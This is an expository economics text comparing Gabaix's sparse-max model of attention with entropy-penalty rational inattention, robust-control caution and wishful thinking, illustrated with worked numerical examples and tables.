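$$\max_m\; E\big[u(a(x,m),x)\big] - \kappa\sum_i m_i^\alpha,$$

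where $a(x,m)$ is the action she takes with weights $m$.

To solve this problem exactly, she would have to work out her best action under every possible set of weights, and how well off each would leave her. That is harder than the decision she wanted to simplify. If she simplified this problem too, she would have to decide how much to simplify it, and so on. Gabaix notes that economists have recognised this infinite regress since Simon's work in the 1950s.

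Gabaix avoids this difficulty by having her solve an easier problem first. She chooses the weights using the variables' true variances, but as if the variables were uncorrelated and her utility were linear-quadratic. Then she chooses the action using her exact utility function and the perceived values.

The easier problem has a simple form. Measure each variable as a deviation from its default, so that the default is zero. If she gives a variable weight $m$, her perception falls short by $(1-m)x$, and her action falls short by $a_x(1-m)x$, where $a_x$ is the amount by which a fully attentive person would change her action for each unit of $x$. Near an optimum, small mistakes in the action have only a second-order effect on utility, so the loss is ½$|u_{aa}|$ times the square of the mistake, where $u_{aa}$ measures how sharply utility curves around the best action. Averaging over $x$ gives

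$$\tfrac12(1-m)^2\Lambda, \qquad \Lambda = \sigma^2 a_x^2\,|u_{aa}|.$$

She gains half of $\Lambda$ by moving from no attention to full attention. She should therefore attend more to a variable if it varies a lot, if it should move her action a lot, or if mistakes reduce her utility a lot. With quadratic utility the formula is exact.

The agent in Gabaix's model still has to know roughly how much each variable matters. Gabaix replies that she needs this knowledge only at the default, and attributes it to the fast, intuitive mode of thought that Daniel Kahneman calls System 1. This is more plausible for a weekly shop than for a first mortgage. Rational inattention has the same problem, since the person in Matějka and McKay's model finds the best of all possible information structures without effort.

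### Attention functions

Take one variable and a payoff of $-\tfrac12(a-x)^2$, so that $\Lambda = \sigma^2$. The attention weight minimises

$$\tfrac12(1-m)^2\sigma^2 + \kappa m^\alpha.$$

With a fixed cost ($\alpha = 0$), full attention saves $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2$ and costs $\kappa$, so the agent attends fully if $\sigma^2/\kappa$ is at least 2 and ignores the variable otherwise. With a linear cost ($\alpha = 1$), setting the derivative to zero gives $(1-m)\sigma^2 = \kappa$, so $m = \max(1-\kappa/\sigma^2,\,0)$. With a quadratic cost ($\alpha = 2$), the same step gives $(1-m)\sigma^2 = 2\kappa m$, so $m = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2+2\kappa)$.

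| σ²/κ | Fixed cost, α = 0 | Linear cost, α = 1 | Quadratic cost, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Only the linear cost ($\alpha = 1$) combines zero attention to minor variables with a continuous response. When a person is paying no attention to a variable, the marginal benefit of attention is $\sigma^2$. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the marginal cost there is zero, so she gives some attention to every variable, however minor. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the marginal cost there is infinite, so a small weight is never worthwhile and her weight must jump from zero to a large value. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it jumps from 0 to 2/3 when $\sigma^2/\kappa$ passes about 1.84. At $\alpha = 1$, the marginal cost is $\kappa$, so she ignores the variable until its variance exceeds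 $\kappa$, and from there her weight rises smoothly.

Statisticians rely on the same property in the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero by penalising their absolute size. Ridge regression, which penalises their squares, only shrinks them.

Gabaix wants some variables to get exactly zero attention because thousands of facts bear on any decision, including interest rates in Hungary, and people plainly ignore most of them. With a linear cost, a variable gets some attention only if its $\Lambda$ exceeds $\kappa$, so when the $\Lambda$s add up to 5 and $\kappa$ is 1.25, the decision maker attends to fewer than four variables. He wants attention to be continuous because a jump in attention would produce a jump in a demand curve, which he finds empirically implausible. On these grounds he recommends the linear cost, $\alpha = 1$, for most applications, though he acknowledges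 that no experiment has established the exact shape of the attention function. The agreement with the entropy penalty therefore depends on a cost chosen for convenience and a rough fit with psychology.

If $\kappa$ stays fixed, doubling every payoff makes her more attentive. Gabaix also offers a "scale-free" version, in which $\kappa$ is a fixed fraction $\bar\kappa$ of the sum of the $\Lambda$s. Attention then depends only on each variable's importance relative to the others, so a person buying a house ignores the same proportion of detail as a person buying lunch.

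### The same problem with an entropy penalty

Now suppose the person has a normal prior over $x$, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Her payoff is still $-\tfrac12(a-x)^2$, but we subtract $\kappa$ for each nat of mutual information between her signal and $x$. She may choose any signal. Her expected loss before this penalty depends only on the variance of her posterior beliefs, and a normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given variance. Normal posteriors therefore achieve any given loss with the least information, and she acts as if she saw $s = x + \varepsilon$, with normal noise $\varepsilon$. Fulton (2022), in *Choosing what to pay attention to*, credits this result to Sims.

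By Bayes' rule her best action is $ms$, with

$$m = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2},$$

and her posterior variance is $(1-m)\sigma^2$. So her expected loss is $\tfrac12(1-m)\sigma^2$. The entropy of a normal variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so observing the signal reduces her entropy by

$$\tfrac12\ln\sigma^2 - \tfrac12\ln\big((1-m)\sigma^2\big) = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{1-m}.$$

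She therefore chooses $m$ to minimise

$$\tfrac12(1-m)\sigma^2 + \frac{\kappa}{2}\ln\frac{1}{1-m}.$$

The derivative is zero when $\sigma^2 = \kappa/(1-m)$, which gives $m = \max(1-\kappa/\sigma^2,\,0)$. This is the attention function of the sparse max with linear cost. At $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $\kappa = 1$, both people put a weight of 0.75 on $x$.

The agreement is surprising because the two objectives look different. In the sparse max the loss is $\tfrac12(1-m)^2\sigma^2$ and the cost is $\kappa m$, so the marginal condition is $(1-m)\sigma^2 = \kappa$. The marginal condition for the entropy penalty is $\sigma^2 = \kappa/(1-m)$, which becomes the same equation when both sides are multiplied by $1-m$. The losses, however, are 0.125 for the sparse max and 0.5 for the entropy penalty. Both people underreact to $x$, which adds 0.125 to each person's loss. The person with the noisy signal also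 takes actions that vary with the noise, which adds another 0.375 to her loss.

The sparse max matches the entropy model's average action in this case, but it is not a relative-entropy criterion. Its action, $0.75x$, is a fixed function of $x$, so anyone who saw the action could work out $x$ exactly. The mutual information between the action and $x$ is therefore infinite, and an entropy penalty with any positive weight would rule out this behaviour.

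The defaults also differ. Gabaix's is a single value, while the default over actions under the entropy penalty is normal with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2-\kappa = 3$. Reweighting this distribution by $e^{-(a-x)^2/2\kappa}$, as the weighted logit formula requires, gives a normal distribution with mean $0.75x$ and variance 0.75. Its average relative entropy from the default is ½ ln 4 = 0.693 nats, which equals the mutual information. The entropy penalty's default shrinks to a single value only when $\sigma^2 \le \kappa$, in which case she ignores $x$.

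### Two ways to put noise behind the sparse max

Gabaix builds a bridge between the models himself. He considers a person who observes a separate noisy signal about each variable and chooses its relative precision, $T = \sigma^2/\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, at a cost of $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}G(T)$. If the function $G$ satisfies

$$G'(T) = \frac{1}{1+T}\;g'\!\left(\frac{T}{1+T}\right), \qquad g(m) = m^\alpha,$$

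then her action, averaged over the noise, is the sparse max. With $\alpha = 1$, the condition gives $G(T) = \ln(1+T)$. Since $1+T = 1/(1-m)$, the cost of precision is then exactly $\kappa$ times mutual information. With $\alpha = 2$ the cost works out as $\kappa\big(\ln\frac{1}{1-m} - m\big)$, which is not mutual information. So a sparse max with linear cost can stand for the average behaviour of someone with an entropy penalty, and a sparse max with quadratic cost cannot.

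His other way of connecting the two models uses a population in which each person either learns $x$ perfectly, at a fixed cost that differs between people, or ignores it. Suppose the share of people whose cost is at most $k$ is $1-\kappa/(2k)$ for every $k$ above $\kappa/2$. Learning $x$ is worth $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2$. When $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $\kappa = 1$, this is 2, so the 75% of people whose cost is below 2 learn $x$, and the average action is again $0.75x$.

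| σ² = 4, κ = 1 | Sparse max, linear cost | Entropy penalty | Crowd with fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average action | 0.75x | 0.75x | 0.75x |
| Expected loss | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Attention cost | 0.750 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Total | 0.875 | 1.193 | 1.193 |

For every $\sigma^2$ and $\kappa$, the crowd matches the entropy penalty in average loss and average attention cost as well as in average behaviour. The average attention cost is ½κ ln(σ²/κ), which is κ times the mutual information. Data on average actions alone cannot distinguish the three columns, although the sum of loss and attention cost is about a quarter lower under the sparse max. The distribution of individual actions would distinguish them, since the crowd's actions cluster at 0 and $x$, while the entropy penalty predicts a bell curve around $0.75x$.

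Models that agree at a single point can also make different predictions when the environment changes. Luo and Young (2014), in *Signal Extraction and Rational Inattention*, compare a person who has an exogenous noisy signal with one who faces a limit or a penalty on information. When there is one variable, a fixed signal-to-noise ratio and a fixed capacity lead to the same behaviour, but a fixed amount of noise does not. Suppose that the weight starts at 0.75 in each model and the variance of $x$ rises from 4 to 16. The weight stays at 0.75 if capacity is fixed, rises to 0.92 if the noise is fixed, and rises to 0.94 if the penalty per unit of information is fixed.

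With Sims's fixed capacity of $K$ nats, the weight is $m = 1-e^{-2K}$. Gabaix points out that this implies very little capacity. A weight of 0.9 or below requires $K$ to be at most 1.15 nats, or about 1.7 bits, which is less than the information in two evenly likely yes-or-no answers.

### One action that depends on several variables

The models differ when there is more than one variable. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, with variances 4 and 1, and suppose the person chooses a single action $a$ to track $x_1 + x_2$, with payoff $-\tfrac12(a-x_1-x_2)^2$. Let $\kappa = 1.25$, the value the scale-free version gives for $\bar\kappa = 0.25$.

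The sparse max with linear cost treats each variable separately. The weight on $x_1$ is 1 − 1.25/4 = 0.69. The variance of $x_2$ is below $\kappa$, so its weight is zero.

A person with an entropy penalty needs only the sum of the two values, which has variance 5. She observes the sum plus noise and responds with a weight of 1 − 1.25/5 = 0.75. Her average action is $0.75x_1 + 0.75x_2$, so the unimportant variable gets the same weight as the important one. Gabaix calls this uniform dampening and counts it against the entropy approach, since people seem to neglect small considerations more than large ones.

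An analyst can restore selective attention by requiring a separate signal for each variable. The weights then become (0.69, 0), but the person is worse off, because her loss and information cost total 1.85, compared with 1.49 when she may observe the sum. The requirement is an extra constraint on what she can observe, and it does not follow from the entropy penalty. Fulton describes how results in earlier work on firms' pricing depended on this assumption. Firms that had to use independent signals chose one for each shock, while firms free to choose any signal used only one, the fully informed price plus noise.

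### One action for each variable

Now suppose the person chooses two actions, with payoff $-\tfrac12(a_1-x_1)^2-\tfrac12(a_2-x_2)^2$, and the penalty applies to the total mutual information. Learning only the sum is no longer enough. Since the variables are independent and the payoffs separate, each weight solves its own one-variable problem, and the entropy penalty gives weights (0.69, 0), the same as the sparse max.

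Information theorists call this result reverse water-filling. Every variable with a prior variance above $\kappa$ has a posterior variance of $\kappa$, and she learns nothing about the others. Here the variances fall from (4, 1) to (1.25, 1). If $\kappa$ dropped to 0.8, both variances would be 0.8, and the weights would be 0.8 and 0.2. With a fixed capacity, she would use the first 0.69 nats on $x_1$, which would lower its variance to 1, and then divide any further capacity equally between the two variables.

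| Weights on (x₁, x₂), κ = 1.25 | Sparse max, linear cost | Entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One action tracks the sum | (0.69, 0) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| One action for each variable | (0.69, 0) | (0.69, 0) |

Gabaix knows the result, but objects that source-specific attention of this kind needs separate channels, whereas Sims gives people only one. The objection holds for the problem with one action but not for the problem with two, where the person still learns about $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$ even though a single penalty rate applies to all her information. Her attention is selective because mistakes about $x_1$ and $x_2$ harm different decisions.

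A general formula covers both cases when payoffs are quadratic and the variables are normal. Divide the uncertainty into independent combinations of the variables, chosen so that the losses from misjudging each combination simply add up. Let $d_k$ be her expected loss if she learns nothing about combination $k$. Then her weight on it is

$$m_k = \max\Big(1-\frac{\kappa}{2d_k},\;0\Big).$$

If there is one action for each variable, the combinations are $x_1$ and $x_2$, with losses of 2 and 0.5. If there is instead a single action for the sum, they are $x_1+x_2$, with a loss of 2.5, and $x_1-4x_2$, with a loss of zero because it is independent of the sum.

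Miao, Wu and Young (2022), in *Multivariate Rational Inattention*, derive such combinations by having her choose her posterior covariance matrix $\Sigma$ directly. In the one-period version, she minimises $\operatorname{tr}(\Omega\Sigma) - \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\ln\det\Sigma$, where the matrix $\Omega$ gives the loss from each kind of mistake, and $\Sigma$ may not exceed the prior covariance $\Sigma_0$, because she cannot forget what she already knows. The numbers $d_k$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_0^{1/2}\Omega\Sigma_0^{1/2}$. Miao and colleagues call the solution generalised reverse water-filling. They also use semidefinite programming, a numerical method for optimising over matrices, to solve problems in which the variables change over time. In three economic applications, some of their results differ qualitatively from those in earlier work, which restricted the signals more tightly.

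The number of combinations with a positive loss cannot exceed the number of independent actions, so a person with one action to choose never wants more than one signal, however many variables affect the choice.

### Spending, pricing and portfolios

Kőszegi and Matějka (2020), in *Choice Simplification*, use water-filling to explain why people keep separate mental budgets for entertainment, clothing and so on. In their introductory example a person buys two goods. Her taste for each is uncertain, with independent shocks $x_1$ and $x_2$ of variance 1, and a parameter $\theta$ between −1 and 1 says how far the goods substitute for each other. Apart from a constant, her expected utility is

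$$-\frac14\left[\frac{\operatorname{var}(x_1-x_2\mid\text{info})}{1-\theta} + \frac{\operatorname{var}(x_1+x_2\mid\text{info})}{1+\theta}\right].$$

She may observe one taste, the other, their difference or their sum. If the goods are substitutes ($\theta > 0$), the difference matters most, so she thinks about which good she prefers and leaves her total spending fixed, as if she had a budget. If they are complements ($\theta < 0$), she thinks about how much she wants overall and always buys equal amounts, much as some savers divide their retirement savings evenly among the available funds.

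An entropy penalty gives the same pattern without restricting her to one observation. The formula for $m_k$ implies a weight of $1-\kappa(1-\theta)$ on the difference and $1-\kappa(1+\theta)$ on the sum, or zero where these are negative. At $\theta = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.8$ the weights are 0.6 and 0, so her spending on each good responds to her tastes but her total spending stays fixed. In their general model, Kőszegi and Matějka find that a person ranks such combinations by importance and may ignore the least important. They keep the shocks uncorrelated and equally variable, so any difference in attention comes from preferences. Fulton allows correlated shocks, so that when a person learns about one she also learns about another.

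Fulton's applications show how much can depend on whether the model makes agents learn about each item separately. With full information, a monopolist selling in two markets would set a different price in each. If attention is costly, it may choose to learn only about conditions common to both markets and then charge the same price in each. Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp (2010) found that an investor who must study assets one at a time holds too few of them. Fulton lets the investor study portfolios instead, and the investor stays diversified.

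### How the analyst lists the variables

The sparse max applies its weights to whatever variables the analyst lists, so its predictions depend on that list. Suppose $x_1$ in the one-action example is a product's price and $x_2$ is the tax on it. A shopper who sees them as two items ignores the tax and gives the price a weight of 0.69. If the label shows only the total, she gives it a weight of 0.75 and so responds to the tax as well. An entropy penalty predicts 0.75 under either label. Gabaix accepts that dependence on framing is a theoretical drawback but finds it realistic, since shoppers do respond differently to a tax shown separately, and measured attention weights for sales taxes are well below 1.

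Gabaix gives another example in which people predict real wage growth. If they see nominal wage growth and inflation separately and pay more attention to wages, inflation makes them overestimate their gains. With weights of 0.8 on wages and 0.4 on inflation, a rise of five points in both looks like a real gain of two points. The illusion disappears if they see real wage growth directly. Under an entropy penalty, they would shrink their prediction by the same proportion whichever way they see the data, so equal rises in wages and inflation would never look like a real gain.

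The dependence can be extreme. If a total with variance 5 is split into five independent fees, each with variance 1, then at $\kappa = 1.25$ every fee falls below the threshold. A sparse shopper ignores all of them, although she would have given the total a weight of 0.75. A seller could use this to hide a price. A modeller should be wary of it, because a free choice of list brings back the problem of a free reference distribution. This freedom is harmless where the frame is visible, as on a price tag, but much less so where the analyst has to guess how a person divides up her world.

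The sparse max and the entropy penalty agree on average behaviour if the analyst lists the variables as the independent combinations from the water-filling formula. In the sparse max, each combination then has a loss of $d_k(1-m_k)^2$ and a linear cost of $\kappa m_k$, so the best weight is again $1-\kappa/(2d_k)$, or zero if that is negative. In the two-good example, a sparse shopper who thinks in terms of the difference and the sum of her tastes gives them weights of 0.6 and 0, and her total spending stays fixed. If she thinks about each taste separately, she gives both a weight of 0.4, and her total spending moves with her tastes.

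### Payoffs that are not quadratic

Outside the case of quadratic payoffs and normal variables, the sparse max stays easy to solve, but the entropy-penalty problem becomes difficult. For example, suppose a shopper has utility $\ln c_1 + \ln c_2$ and a budget of 3, and perceives both prices as 1 when the true prices are 1 and 2. In Gabaix's procedure, she equates the ratio of marginal utilities to the ratio of perceived prices, so she wants equal amounts of the two goods. She then scales her purchases to exhaust the budget at the true prices, which gives one unit of each. A fully attentive shopper would buy 1.5 and 0.75. Gabaix compares the adjustment to a customer putting something back after a cashier tells her that she has gone over her limit.

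When Gabaix published the model in 2014, nobody had solved this basic consumption problem with an entropy penalty and general utility. Kőszegi and Matějka have since solved it for many goods with quadratic utility. Even a problem with one continuous variable can be difficult. Gabaix cites a case in which the optimal actions bunch at separate points, so the solution is not smooth and has to be computed numerically. Matějka uses this bunching to explain why sellers move between a few fixed prices, which is a prediction the entropy model makes and the sparsity model does not.

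The agreement on average behaviour does not hold in the two-state example. Let $x$ be 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, with a default of 0.7, the prior probability of state 1. In state 1 a sparse decision maker perceives a value of at least 0.7, so she takes action 1. In state 2 she perceives $0.7(1-m)$, and she switches to action 2 when this falls below 0.5, that is, when the weight $m$ exceeds 2/7. So for any weight she either takes action 1 in both states or never makes a mistake. A decision maker with an entropy penalty at $\kappa = 0.5$ errs 4% of the time in state 1 and 30% of the time in state 2. A population of sparse decision makers with different weights could reproduce the 30%, but none of them would err in state 1.

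## Checking that the penalty describes attention and not caution or optimism

A relative-entropy penalty can come from limited attention, but it can also come from the caution of someone who distrusts her own probabilities or the optimism of someone who likes to believe good news. Neither caution nor optimism involves learning, yet models of both penalise beliefs about the state for departing from the prior. A modeller who starts with such a penalty therefore still has to show that it represents attention.

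### Caution and optimism from one identity

Suppose the person has committed to one action. She then faces a fixed list of payoffs, one $u(\omega)$ for each state, which decision theorists call an act. The identity that solved the fixed-default problem works here too, with states in place of actions and the prior $\mu$ in place of the default. For any function $g$ of the state and any belief $p$,

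$$E_p[g] - \kappa D(p\,\|\,\mu) = \kappa\ln E_\mu\big[e^{g/\kappa}\big] - \kappa D(p\,\|\,p^*), \qquad p^*(\omega)\propto\mu(\omega)\,e^{g(\omega)/\kappa}.$$

As before, the left side is largest at $p = p^*$, where it equals $\kappa\ln E_\mu[e^{g/\kappa}]$. Setting $g = u$ gives the optimist's value of the act. Setting $g=-u$ and reversing the sign of both sides gives the cautious person's value:

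$$\max_p\big\{E_p[u]-\kappa D(p\,\|\,\mu)\big\} = \kappa\ln E_\mu\big[e^{u/\kappa}\big], \qquad \min_p\big\{E_p[u]+\kappa D(p\,\|\,\mu)\big\} = -\kappa\ln E_\mu\big[e^{-u/\kappa}\big].$$

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced the cautious version to economics in 2001 as multiplier preferences, in their work on robust control. The person fears that her probability model is wrong, so she evaluates each act as if an opponent could shift the probabilities against her, with a penalty of $\kappa$ for each nat of the shift. A low $\kappa$ means she has a lot of doubt about her model. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, gave axioms for the criterion and showed how to measure its parameters from a person's choices.

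*Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy 2019) gives the optimistic version. A person enjoys looking forward to good outcomes, so she would like to believe they are likely. She can choose her belief, but the further it is from an objective observer's, the harder it is to sustain. The paper borrows the relative-entropy penalty from Hansen and Sargent and reverses its role. Here $\kappa$ measures how hard it is for her to deceive herself.

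In the running example, action 1 has an expected payoff of 0.7 under the prior. At $\kappa=0.5$ the cautious person and the wishful thinker value it differently, though neither has learned anything about the state. The cautious person evaluates it as if state 1 had probability 0.24, which gives an expected payoff of 0.24, and the penalty on the opponent adds 0.225, for a value of 0.465. The wishful thinker raises the probability of state 1 to 0.945, and the penalty subtracts 0.095, for a value of 0.850.

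### Why a single act gives no reason to learn

Hashidate shows that, for a single act, the wishful formula cannot be read as an attention problem. The formula maximises an expected payoff minus a penalty for moving beliefs away from the prior, and this movement is easy to mistake for learning. Hashidate writes down the attention problem that this reading would require, in which the person chooses an information structure, incurs a penalty of $\kappa$ times the mutual information, and then receives the payoff of the act to which she has already committed.

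When the act is fixed, the agent's expected payoff is linear in her belief. Her posteriors must average to the prior, so her average expected payoff is the same as under the prior, whatever signals she chooses. She would bear the information cost for no benefit, so she acquires no information, and the value of the problem is exactly $E_\mu[u]$.

Suppose she uses the imperfect signal from the running example but must take action 1 whatever it shows. Her average payoff is still 0.7. At $\kappa=0.5$ the penalty for using the signal is 0.143, so she ends up with 0.557.

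Unless the act pays the same in every state, the cautious value is strictly below $E_\mu[u]$ and the wishful value is strictly above it. Hashidate calculates that each gap is exactly $\kappa$ times the relative entropy of the prior from the distorted belief, or 0.235 for the cautious person and 0.150 for the wishful thinker. So neither formula can be the value of an attention problem with only one act.

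A person who pays attention ends up with one of several posteriors, some above the prior and some below, which average to the prior. The wishful thinker holds only one belief, 0.945, so there is no belief on the other side of the prior to offset it.

### The ordering when there is a menu

With several actions to choose from, information has a use, since she can fit the action to what she learns. Hashidate proves that for any finite menu the four values have a fixed order:

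$$\max_a\Big(-\kappa\ln E_\mu\big[e^{-u(a,\omega)/\kappa}\big]\Big)\;\le\;\max_a E_\mu[u(a,\omega)]\;\le\;\text{RI}\;\le\;\max_a\;\kappa\ln E_\mu\big[e^{u(a,\omega)/\kappa}\big],$$

where RI is the value of the rational-inattention problem, the expected-log formula derived earlier from a chosen default. The first inequality holds for each act separately. The second holds because an inattentive person can always ignore the state and take the best action under the prior. For the third, the expected logarithm of the sum $\sum_a q(a)e^{u(a,\omega)/\kappa}$ is at most the logarithm of its expectation. That expectation is a weighted average over actions, so it cannot exceed its largest term.

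| κ | Cautious | No information | Rational inattention | Wishful thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.291 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.913 |
| 0.5 | 0.465 | 0.700 | 0.758 | 0.850 |
| 1 | 0.584 | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.790 |
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.749 |

The cautious value rises with $\kappa$, while the values for rational inattention and wishful thinking fall or stay level. This gives a quick check on an applied paper: if a higher $\kappa$ makes the person better off, the penalty applies to her doubts and not to her attention.

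The first bound holds with equality only if one of the best actions under the prior gives the same payoff in every state. The second does when she chooses to learn nothing, which in the running example means $\kappa \ge 1/\ln(7/3) \approx 1.18$. Equality in the third requires every action she uses to maximize $E_\mu[e^{u/\kappa}]$, and the sum over actions to be the same in every state. Symmetric problems satisfy both conditions. If the two states were equally likely, for example, rational inattention and wishful thinking would both have value 0.717 at $\kappa=0.5$.

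Two people with the same value of the criterion can behave differently. In that symmetric case, the inattentive person matches the state 88.1% of the time. The wishful thinker takes the same action every time and matches the state half the time, but believes she matches it 88.1% of the time. A welfare analyst who looked only at the criterion would rate them equally well off.

For a menu with one act, the single-act result shows that only the middle two of the four values coincide, unless the act has a constant payoff. For action 1 alone, the values are 0.465, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.850. Hashidate's appendix incorrectly states that all four values coincide for a menu with one act.

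### Tests on choices and beliefs

A safe alternative separates the models cleanly. Let the person choose between action 1, which pays 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and a safe option that pays $s$ in both. An inattentive person never uses an option if the condition on the default, evaluated for that option, gives a number no greater than one. She therefore always takes action 1 if $E_\mu[e^{(s-u)/\kappa}]\le1$, and she always takes the safe option if $E_\mu[e^{(u-s)/\kappa}]\le1$. Rearranged, these conditions are

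$$s \le -\kappa\ln E_\mu\big[e^{-u/\kappa}\big] = 0.465 \qquad\text{and}\qquad s \ge \kappa\ln E_\mu\big[e^{u/\kappa}\big] = 0.850.$$

In the attention problem, the cautious value and the wishful value are the two ends of the range of safe payments for which it is worth paying attention.

| Safe payment | Cautious | No information | Wishful | Inattentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.465 | Action 1 | Action 1 | Action 1 | Action 1 |
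| 0.465 to 0.7 | Safe | Action 1 | Action 1 | Varies with the state |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | Safe | Safe | Action 1 | Varies with the state |
| Above 0.85 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

At $s=0.7$, for example, the inattentive person takes action 1 about 70% of the time in state 1 and 24% of the time in state 2. The other three people choose the same way in both states. The cautious column is for someone who must pick one option outright, but even if she could hedge by tossing a coin, her choice probabilities would not depend on the state. An experimenter who knows the state in each trial can therefore detect attention without estimating $\kappa$.

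Separating optimism and caution from ordinary tastes is harder. Because the logarithm is increasing, the wishful thinker ranks acts as an expected-utility maximiser with utility $e^{u/\kappa}$ would. Caplin and Leahy suggest combining choices with reports of beliefs. They cite a 1968 study by Knox and Inkster, who interviewed bettors at a race track and found that those who had just placed a bet rated their horse's chances higher than those still waiting in line did. In a later experiment they cite, people predicted an outcome, received a stake in it, and predicted again. They tended to reverse their prediction if the stake paid on the outcome they had thought less likely. Attention alone would not produce this, because what a person learns leaves her beliefs equal to her prior on average, whichever outcome pays her.

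The cautious person similarly ranks acts as an expected-utility maximiser with utility $-e^{-u/\kappa}$ would. Bets with known odds are needed to distinguish her doubt about the probabilities from ordinary risk aversion. At $\kappa=0.5$, she values a coin toss that pays 1 or 0 at 0.5 if she trusts the coin, but she values a bet with the same payoffs at only 0.283 if it depends on a state whose odds she merely estimates to be 50–50. A risk-averse person who trusts her estimate would be indifferent between the two bets.

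The models also make different predictions about delay. In Caplin and Leahy's example, a task costs a person 1 if she does it now. If she delays, it costs 0.5 or 2, with even odds, depending on whether she turns out to be free or busy. The expected cost of delay is 1.25, so an objective person acts now. At $\kappa=1$ the wishful thinker convinces herself that she has an 82% chance of being free, which lowers her expected cost to 0.77. Adding the cost of the distortion brings it to 0.99, still below 1, so she always delays. An inattentive person with the same $\kappa$ delays only about 2% of the time, and more often when she will be free.

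Caution can also involve more than one penalty parameter. Hashidate's main result concerns someone who weighs several forecasts, doubts each of them, and also doubts the weights. A single relative-entropy formula describes her in general only if both doubts have the same penalty parameter. Otherwise the $\kappa$ an analyst infers blends the two parameters, in a proportion that depends on how much of an act's variance comes from disagreement between the forecasts. In Hashidate's example, two forecasts agree on the chance of a normal year but not on the chances of a boom or a crash. With parameters of 1 and 3, an analyst would infer a $\kappa$ of 1 from a claim that pays in a normal year and 1.06 from a claim that pays in a boom.

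### The same formulas as growth rates

The formulas also describe processes in which nobody has any attitude to information. *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth* (Robson, Samuelson and Steiner, 2023) shows that rational inattention is equivalent to choosing the portfolio that grows fastest, and that wishful thinking is equivalent to maximising growth when each person faces her own independent risk.

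To see the first equivalence, treat each action as an asset that multiplies the money in it by $e^{u(a,\omega)/\kappa}$. An investor who keeps a share $q(a)$ of her wealth in each asset has an expected growth rate of

$$\sum_\omega\mu(\omega)\ln\sum_a q(a)\,e^{u(a,\omega)/\kappa},$$

which is the expected-log value divided by $\kappa$. The best portfolio is therefore the optimal default. At $\kappa=0.5$, asset 1 multiplies money by 7.389 in state 1 and leaves it unchanged in state 2, and asset 2 does the reverse. She holds 76.3% in asset 1, and her wealth grows at 1.516 per period, which is 0.758/0.5. After state 1, 96% of the money is in asset 1, and after state 2, 30% is. These are exactly the inattentive person's choice probabilities, although the investor knows nothing about the state beforehand.

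Robson and colleagues then replace the investor with a large population in which each person picks one asset each period. If everyone faces the same state, as in a recession, the population's wealth grows fastest when 76.3% of people pick asset 1. If each person draws her own state, the population's wealth grows by the average return, so it grows fastest when everyone picks asset 1. Wealth then grows at 1.700 per period, or 0.850/0.5, which is the wishful value. At the end of a period, the owner of a randomly chosen dollar was in state 1 with probability 0.945, which is the wishful thinker's belief.

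Both results arise because nearly all the wealth eventually goes to people who had an unusually lucky run, and their share of the population shrinks exponentially. The rate at which it shrinks is the mutual information when everyone faces the same state (0.246 nats, or about 22% per period) and the relative entropy of the distorted belief when they face separate states (0.191 nats, or about 17%).

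When the model is fitted to market data that count dollars rather than people, the choices can match the weighted logit formula perfectly even if no one has paid attention to anything. The remedy is to look at what individuals chose before the state occurred, without weighting each person by how well they did.

The growth model also gives a simple measure of the harm from a wrong prior. If the error is not too large, an investor who optimises for $\mu'$ when her true prior is $\mu$ loses $D(\mu\,\|\,\mu')$ from her growth rate, whatever the payoffs. An investor who treats the two states as equally likely loses 0.082. Multiplied by $\kappa$, this is 0.041, the amount by which the 50–50 default fell short of the chosen one in the running example.

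Samuelson and Steiner (2023), in *Growth and Likelihood*, extend the equivalence to constrained portfolios, such as those subject to a regulator's limits. They calculate each asset's expected share of wealth at the end of a period. With returns fixed, the best feasible portfolio minimizes relative entropy from those shares. Without constraints the relative entropy is zero, which is the familiar condition that the default must equal the overall choice probabilities.

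### Attention and doubt in the same problem

A person may both pay for attention and distrust her prior. Hansen, Miao and Xing (2024), in *Robust Inattentive Discrete Choice*, put both in one problem:

$$\max_{P}\;\min_{p}\;\Big\{E_{p,P}[u(a,\omega)] - \kappa\, I + \xi\, D(p\,\|\,\mu)\Big\}.$$

Here $P$ and $I$ are her choice probabilities and their mutual information with the state, as before. The minimum over $p$ represents her doubt about the prior, with coefficient $\xi$. The two relative-entropy terms have opposite signs and measure different things, so a single coefficient cannot represent both.

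Hansen and colleagues show that she behaves like an ordinary inattentive person with the worst-case prior $p$ instead of $\mu$. This prior is proportional to $\mu(\omega)e^{-v(\omega)/\xi}$, where $v(\omega)$ is $\kappa$ times the logarithm of the denominator in the choice formula. It gives extra weight to states in which she expects to do badly after allowing for the cost of attention. They stress that the worst-case prior is a device for finding a robust choice and does not represent what she believes.

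As $\xi$ grows without limit, the problem becomes ordinary rational inattention. As $\kappa$ grows without limit, the decision maker learns nothing and is only cautious, though she may still randomise. In the running example with $\xi=0.5$, a cautious person raises her value from 0.465 to 0.544 by taking action 1 with probability 0.71 in every state.

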